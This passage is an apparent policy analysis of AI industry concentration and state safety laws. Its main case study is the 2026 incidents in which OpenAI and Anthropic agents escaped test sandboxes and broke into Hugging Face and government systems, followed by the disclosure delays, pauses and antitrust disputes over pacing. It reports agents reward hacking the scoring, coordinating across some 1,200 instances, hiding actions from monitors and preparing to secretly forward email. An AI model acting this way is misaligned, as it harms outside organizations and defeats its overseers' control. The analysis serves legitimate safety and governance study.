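- **Status (7) and media influence (7).** Officials defer to technical experts and well-known executives, and companies shape press coverage.

Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were important in AI policy, though a fifth expected them to become important. This was a year and a half before Leading the Future launched.

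Concentration could lead to weak laws partly because, when only a few companies understand the most capable models, lawmakers have to learn about the dangers from the businesses they want to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the same point and argues that concentrated resources and rapid innovation make regulatory capture more likely. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise within government and funding researchers independently of industry.

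The study defines capture as industry influence that leads to a result that harms the public interest, and most interviewees did not think American AI policy had reached that point. Their views predate all the laws described here, and the sample was small and left out the companies' side. The counts also show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often it changed a law. New York comes closer to meeting the definition because lobbyists did get the bill changed. Whether the change harmed the public depends on whether the ban would have worked, and people who share Hochul's view that the bill was too vague would say it would not have.

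### Do the leaders want to keep out smaller rivals?

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, stayed neutral at best on the state's SB 53 in 2025 and endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. That September it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. OpenAI may have changed its position because it had become more worried. It made the September call after its own systems had attacked an outside organization, but it had endorsed the Illinois bill before the attack.

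A less flattering explanation is that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A former congressional staffer told Wei that big companies might like to turn their existing practices into law, because competitors would have to match them while the big companies spent little more. But most of the interviewees who discussed rules that were weak or captured by industry feared that companies would get too little regulation. Only three of the 17 interviews mentioned using regulation to affect competition.

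The laws' thresholds also count against this explanation. In New York and Illinois, a startup has no duties unless it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If it does and earns $500 million a year or less, it must publish a short report covering details such as the model's release date and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only companies above the revenue threshold have to publish a safety framework or, in Illinois, pay for an audit. Even those costs are small compared with the cost of training. An economist told Wei that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs."

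*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. More examples of such lobbying would have strengthened its case against a central AI regulator.

The new laws are most likely to affect rivals that are large and have weak safety practices. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish safety frameworks, so the laws require less change from them than from a company like xAI, which received an F in the Future of Life Institute's index. This may give the two leaders an advantage. But if companies are cutting back on safety to compete, the public would gain too, because a rule that binds every large developer makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage.

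Regulation may also have become easier for companies to support. OpenAI opposed a bill that would have made it liable for harm, and two years later endorsed one that mainly requires it to keep its own promises and caps fines at $3 million. The second bill's audit requirement is an exception to this trend, since neither California's SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act has one. Overall, the evidence that companies weakened these laws is much stronger than the evidence that they used them against small competitors.

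The exemption for smaller companies weakens the law's safety protections. New York's sponsors wanted a threshold based on spending on computing power, partly because some developers raise billions from investors before they have much revenue. That threshold would also have covered Chinese developers, which tend to earn less. Under the final law, a developer in either position could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a plan for preventing catastrophe.

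## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who decided and who was told

The new state laws depend on developers to notice and report their own failures. In 2026 several developers lost control of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks) while training or testing them. The agents entered the computers of organizations that had no part in the tests. None of the incidents came close to an existential catastrophe, but loss of control could lead to one, and the incidents show how developers behave when it happens on a small scale.

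### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI reported in August that agents had gotten out on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

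The nonprofit evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scoring.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent communicating with others and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, made fixes and resumed its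 cybersecurity tests on July 7, one day before agents got out again. Axios described this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

So a few employees decided to continue a test that put outsiders at risk, and the outsiders had no say. It is less clear that competition influenced the decision. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' communication was. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." Having fewer rivals might have made a difference if Bonta is right, but it would not have changed much if OpenAI's explanation is complete.

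Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the breach on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began to investigate its agents on July 19, after they had attacked its infrastructure and set off another alert. By July 20, it had connected them to the breach.

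That sequence fits the externality argument quite well. OpenAI caught agents damaging its own systems through its monitoring, but it didn't know for days about the harm to Hugging Face. It has since expanded its monitoring, which suggests it could have watched more closely before.

### How long it took to tell people

The table compares five cases from 2026. "By" marks the latest date by which the developer must have known.

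| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected or the public were told | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 (Hugging Face), July 21 (public) | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, then OpenAI its own role |
| OpenAI agent and an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | by September 10 | September 10 | OpenAI |
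| OpenAI agents and US federal websites | summer | by September 25 | September 25 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent and an outside chatbot | September 20 | within minutes, according to California | by September 25 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models and three organizations | from April | by July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it linked its agents to the breach there, and told the public the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI could not have kept its role quiet for long. In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the event. Until then, the Australian authorities could not have investigated the intrusion or warned anyone unless they had noticed it themselves. At Google, about four months passed between a test incident and public confirmation.

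California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a serious incident to report it. Even if that deadline applied to the Medicare case, the report would go to California, not Australia. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI contacted four Australian government bodies. Australia began a forensic investigation after an agent read nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026).

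A long delay in disclosing an incident can mean that the company hid it or didn't know about it. There is more evidence for the second explanation. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had rated two newly disclosed incidents critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. NDTV reported that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by September 26.

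Late discovery is not much more reassuring than concealment, because it means that the only people with access to the evidence weren't looking at it. Outsiders found some of it anyway. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported it.

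California alleges that OpenAI also held information back. When the state sued in November, OpenAI had told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had publicly reported 27, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegations, and the incidents OpenAI reported are not confirmed attacks. Some may have been too minor to announce. But the state learned of the unannounced incidents only by investigating, which few of the people affected could have done.

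Delays in disclosure were common across the industry. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. The list omits undisclosed incidents, so the true median is probably longer.

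OpenAI appears in most of the cases described here, but this doesn't show that it was the most careless developer. OpenAI published reports under a new disclosure framework from September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), and a company that searches harder will find more incidents. Anthropic was also reviewing many episodes. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that the two companies were examining tens of thousands between them.

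### An investigation by invitation

METR's inquiry is the best outside evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and it took place because OpenAI agreed to it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the range of dates they could examine and could remove any nonpublic information from their report. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so it left out most of the evidence about who at OpenAI had known what.

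METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI was forthcoming. The company invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. OpenAI described the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

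METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they admit in a footnote that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. Any investigator who relies on developers' invitations would face the same problem. The National Transportation Safety Board does not face it with American airlines, because it investigates crashes whether or not the airline wants it to.

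METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and whether a developer's planned fixes would work, The Decoder reported. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Having more developers would not produce investigators with the access this requires, and might leave the few qualified people with more companies to cover. A government could appoint such investigators regardless of the number of developers.

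### One contractor, several developers

Several of the incidents were connected. Tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models for developers, were involved in the incidents at both Meta and Google. OpenAI has also mentioned an incident involving Irregular and another involving the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said both were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

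Anthropic's case looks similar in one respect. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. Either a contractor or Anthropic itself could have misconfigured the tests, so this description alone doesn't connect the breaches to Irregular.

A shared contractor can produce a common-cause failure. As an invented example, suppose five developers each hire a different contractor, and each contractor has a 2% chance per year of leaving a test environment open to the internet. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is almost 10%, but the chance that all five do is about three in a billion. If all five developers hire the same contractor, the chance of a mistake falls to 2%, but it could expose all of them.

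Whether sharing one contractor is safer depends on how much damage one escaped system could do. Sharing reduces the risk of disaster if a single escape would be enough to cause one, and raises it if the world could contain one escaped system but not five at once. A contractor with several clients can also fix a mistake for all of them once somebody finds it.

Developers also use similar training methods. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack partly to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well without doing the task properly, and says every current frontier language model has this problem. When California sued, OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the state had singled the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. That may be a weak legal defense, but it is important to the question of concentration, because if all developers train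 their models in much the same way, adding another developer does not add an independent chance of getting the training right.

### Would more developers have helped?

The number of incidents probably depends more on how many agents are running than on how many companies run them. Suppose an agent got into somebody else's systems in one run out of 100,000. Ten million runs would produce about 100 incidents, whether five companies or fifty carried them out. More developers would cause more incidents if they ran more agents in total or took less care with each one.

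They would probably do both. Newcomers would add their own tests to existing companies' tests, but the Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that developers behind the frontier take fewer precautions. Good monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors. A company short of money would be tempted to do without it. Every new developer might also have to learn the same lessons from its own accidents.

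A company can cause an incident with a frontier model it didn't build. In October, AI agents probed Epoch AI's live website during an experiment, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). According to the article, the research firm Trajectory Labs said the agents were running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Limiting the number of developers would not prevent cases like this unless the developers also restricted what their customers could do.

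The response to the July attack offers some evidence against concentration. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the breach with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters could not distinguish its investigation from an attack. It instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This meant it did not have to send the stolen credentials in its records to another company. If the only capable models had belonged to a few American companies with similar filters, the investigation would have been harder.

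This shows that having another supplier helps after an accident, but not that it would have prevented one. OpenAI could have solved the same problem by giving Hugging Face a less restricted model, and it later added the company to its program for trusted defenders. That solution works only if the developer is willing to help, which is awkward when its own agents carried out the attack.

### The pauses and the shelved release

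OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work after these incidents, although no regulator had ordered them to and their rivals carried on. This is evidence against the strongest claims on both sides, which are that AI companies care nothing about harm to outsiders and that they can never let rivals gain ground. The halts contradict the second claim but only weaken the first, because a company that didn't care about outsiders could still have had other reasons to stop.

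On July 25 OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. OpenAI announced these steps on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At that time, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of its work on Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted the large run on August 28.

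OpenAI's second pause followed another escape on September 20, when an agent in training got limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. A month earlier, the company had said that its teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. If that standard applied to this alert and the allegation is true, OpenAI let the run continue about 90 minutes past its own deadline.

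OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." It resumed on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not tell the public until October 23, about three weeks later.

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review that found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

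Anthropic took narrower measures. At the end of August, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside organizations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Stopping outside tests removes one source of accidents, but it also means fewer outsiders can check the models.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. This was probably a bigger sacrifice than a short pause, although OpenAI launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). Shelving a release protects customers, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI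 had never intended to release the model that drove that attack.

The pauses were short, but two weeks is more than a quarter of the time that a leading model typically stays ahead. OpenAI gave up that time without any promise from its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a company pauses on its own when it thinks the risk to itself is high enough. That could describe OpenAI in July, when its agents had just taken control of parts of its infrastructure. A company that pauses for this reason is less likely to pause over dangers that fall mostly on other people.

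OpenAI also judged for itself when it was safe to start again. Incidents continued afterward, though the one it disclosed on November 18 was milder. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported that an agent had prepared to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never did so. OpenAI disclosed this within a few weeks, much sooner than it had disclosed the Medicare incident.

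The federal government showed little interest in imposing a pause. In September President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." California is trying to impose outside limits through its lawsuit, which relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count many more violations. The state is also asking for an injunction, which would matter more than fines of that size because OpenAI could not lift it by deciding that its own safeguards were good enough.

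## The 2026 proposal to slow down together, and the antitrust objection

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in the summer of 2026, each risked losing ground to rivals that kept going. If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would have to give up its position. A few companies can reach and keep such an agreement more easily than many can, which may be the best safety argument for concentration. Suppose each company has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. The chance that every company does so is then 66% in an agreement among four and 0.5% in an agreement among fifty.

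Such an agreement is legally risky in the United States, even for four companies, because competitors that jointly hold back their products can violate antitrust law. A good motive may not be a defense.

### Amodei's three steps

The idea of slowing down together is older than 2026. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead, an antitrust researcher, thinks none could be confident that the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July.

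On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act as agents. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought models were good enough to learn from. AI had also begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. His plan has three steps:

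- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.
- **Coordination among companies in democratic countries.** The companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a model that can break into software on its own at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to show that the model met set alignment standards before taking it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how much they use AI to improve AI.
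- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. These could range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that he had not explained how he got from one incident to that forecast. The objection is fair as to the date, but the case for slowing down would still stand if the danger were several years away.

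Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right," and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during testing.

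According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins," and China's government did not welcome one either.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

On November 30, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully delivered the access they promised. He thinks real employee-like access is expensive and annoying to provide because even a company with no safety failures to hide has trade secrets to protect.

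Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It now waits 14 days after training a new model before using that model for capabilities research on the next one, and has moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

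Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay was a bigger concession than the pauses that followed the summer's attacks. It lasted six weeks, nearly as long as a leading model typically stays ahead. But Anthropic itself chose the length, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, when a reputation for caution may have been good for business.

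His November essay also outlined a possible law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and accept independent tests and embedded evaluators. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model to build a more powerful successor. The government could block a model it judged unsafe. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

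### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they judge most agreements under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se," which means they accept no justification. For example, if two cement companies agree to close their factories every fourth week, cement becomes scarcer and more expensive, and the companies can't defend the agreement by showing that it reduced air pollution.

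An agreement to pause AI has the same form, since competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products. Felstead thinks a court might therefore condemn it without considering the reasons for it. The wording could matter a great deal to a court. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

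Safety might not count as a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so an industry could not argue that competition was too dangerous in its own case. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, because its dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are neither buying nor selling anything.

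Antitrust law deals badly with the externality behind the dispute about concentration. A court in an antitrust case asks what customers lose when competition weakens, but the case for pacing depends on harm to everyone else. A slowdown could make a chatbot subscription slightly worse and the world much safer, and the judge would have no established way to count that added safety.

The features that would make a pause work also make it easier to prosecute. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed the tests, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until all had met set safety thresholds. If each company decided for itself whether to stop, there would be no agreement and little legal risk, but the companies would have little reason to trust each other. The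 pause would be more likely to last if they promised to stop, notified each other, checked compliance and penalized cheating. But Felstead points out that those arrangements are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

### The lawsuit against four developers

A lawsuit based on this legal theory followed within a week of Amodei's September essay. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that the agreement makes subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

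The plaintiffs rely on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. Their complaint, quoted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say the request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

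Altman's and Musk's public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a deal, because neither named a speed, a date or a product. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence that the companies were cooperating, but they could have been sharing safety research, which is usually legal. Anthropic's delay would be hard to use against the company if it made that decision independently.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety. The plaintiffs ask for an injunction and treble damages, or three times the actual loss. As a hypothetical example, if ten million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for a year, the companies would owe $720 million.

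SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take the claims against it to arbitration. The plaintiffs objected in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, the judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether a slowdown agreement existed or was illegal.

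By contrast, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco in November to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide. If the nonprofits won, all five companies would have to stop without an agreement among themselves.

### Sharing warnings and agreeing on speed

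People who want legal protection for coordination argue that fear of lawsuits deters companies from coordinating even if they would eventually win. *Buist* supports this argument. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials decide not to. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described the same worry inside the companies and noted that Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows.

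Federal officials were unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that the leading companies might be trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That would be much broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, which helps explain Ferguson's suspicion.

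His predecessor Lina Khan, who has often disagreed with the Trump administration, also opposed special treatment. She argued that existing law can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The department was also considering new guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse."

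Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement by the department and the FTC on sharing information about cyberattacks. It reassured companies that they could exchange technical details, such as an attack's signature or a way to block it. Those details differ from the prices, costs or business plans that competitors could use to collude. AI developers could presumably warn one another in the same way if they found, for example, that agents were escaping through a particular kind of test environment.

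A company that gives a warning of this kind tells a rival how to make its product safer but not when to release it. Pacing requires companies to discuss capabilities, training plans and release dates, which are close to the information that the 2014 statement left out. Kanter is right that safety cooperation is already legal in the case of warnings, but this does not settle the companies' question about speed. He also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. That is doubtful if each company would slow down only when it expected its rivals to, as happens at some levels of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

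The table arranges the options roughly from the least to the most legal risk.

| Form of cooperation | Does it bind rivals to slow down? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A law orders every developer to pause at a set threshold | yes | very low, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy |
| Companies share attack signatures and vulnerabilities | no | low if they leave out business plans |
| One company pauses on its own | no | low, since there is no agreement |
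| Companies fund safety research together but set their own timetables | no | fairly low, depending on the details |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | yes | substantial, but easier to defend |
| Companies sign an agreement to pause | yes | high, and possibly illegal per se |

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17 by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, which can review a planned collaboration and say whether they would challenge it. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another did not want agencies or courts to weigh competition against safety, because this is outside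 their expertise and could invite similar excuses for other goals. A third thought developers had already shown that they lacked the incentives to prevent harm, and preferred regulation in advance.

Guidance would help with warnings and joint research, but it would not fully protect an agreement on speed. It sets out what the agencies intend to do, and courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* can still sue. The most secure way to slow everyone down is therefore a law, as Felstead also concludes. This weakens the argument for concentration, because a legal speed limit does not depend on companies trusting one another. Having few companies would help mainly by making inspections easier.

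### The case that pacing is a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that limit output or fix prices to raise their profits. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing AI development would work the same way. AI companies spend enormous sums on training because they fear being overtaken. If they all agreed to slow down, they could spend less and keep their positions. Newcomers would have to meet rules that only rich companies can afford, and limits on open-weight models would remove a cheaper alternative.

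The magazine compares the plan to an episode in railroad history. American railroads wanted to keep prices high, but some secretly gave customers discounts. The railroads lobbied for a rule that made every railroad publish its rates, which exposed the cheats. Embedded evaluators could similarly help an AI cartel by revealing which company was secretly training a stronger model.

Il Foglio makes a more economic version of the argument. Anthropic has accepted evaluators voluntarily and wants governments to impose them on its rivals. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired Accenture, a consulting company, as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That would be 40% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million. A smaller company would probably pay less, but evaluation could still take a much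 larger share of its revenue than of Anthropic's.

The magazine also questions the evaluators' independence. Accenture earns a large fee from the company it evaluates. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic choose Anthropic's evaluators. They do not mean that METR's findings are wrong, and METR disagreed with OpenAI about the aims of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack.

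Trump expressed the opposite suspicion. According to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper answered by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unrestrained race is dangerous and wants regulation. But Anthropic is winning that race, and he does not think the industry should police itself.

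Anthropic's record doesn't settle whether it wants a cartel. Its November proposals would let the government block Anthropic's models, would not protect the company from lawsuits over harm those models cause, and would let states pass stricter safety rules in most areas. Yet Anthropic had shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden important parts of state law, according to criticisms that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The cartel argument doesn't require bad faith, since a sincere plan can still protect the companies that are already ahead. Nor does the argument disprove the danger. A slowdown that raised Anthropic's profits could still prevent a disaster, though those profits would give Anthropic a reason to prolong the slowdown after the danger had passed.

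### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint safety document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its terms fall far short of Amodei's plan. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei wrote that its proposals include steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

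Better internal controls and audits do not limit how fast a company can develop AI, so the Accord is less likely to look like an output restriction. For the same reason, the Accord does little to protect a company that decides to be more careful from being overtaken. Anthropic commented after the signing that "you can't do safety from second place," according to the criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

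The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding," but no court can enforce it, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. A company that ignores the Accord risks only embarrassment, not the fine it could face for breaking Illinois's audit law. The Accord's one advantage over a deal among the four defendants in *Buist* is that Meta signed it too.

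### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

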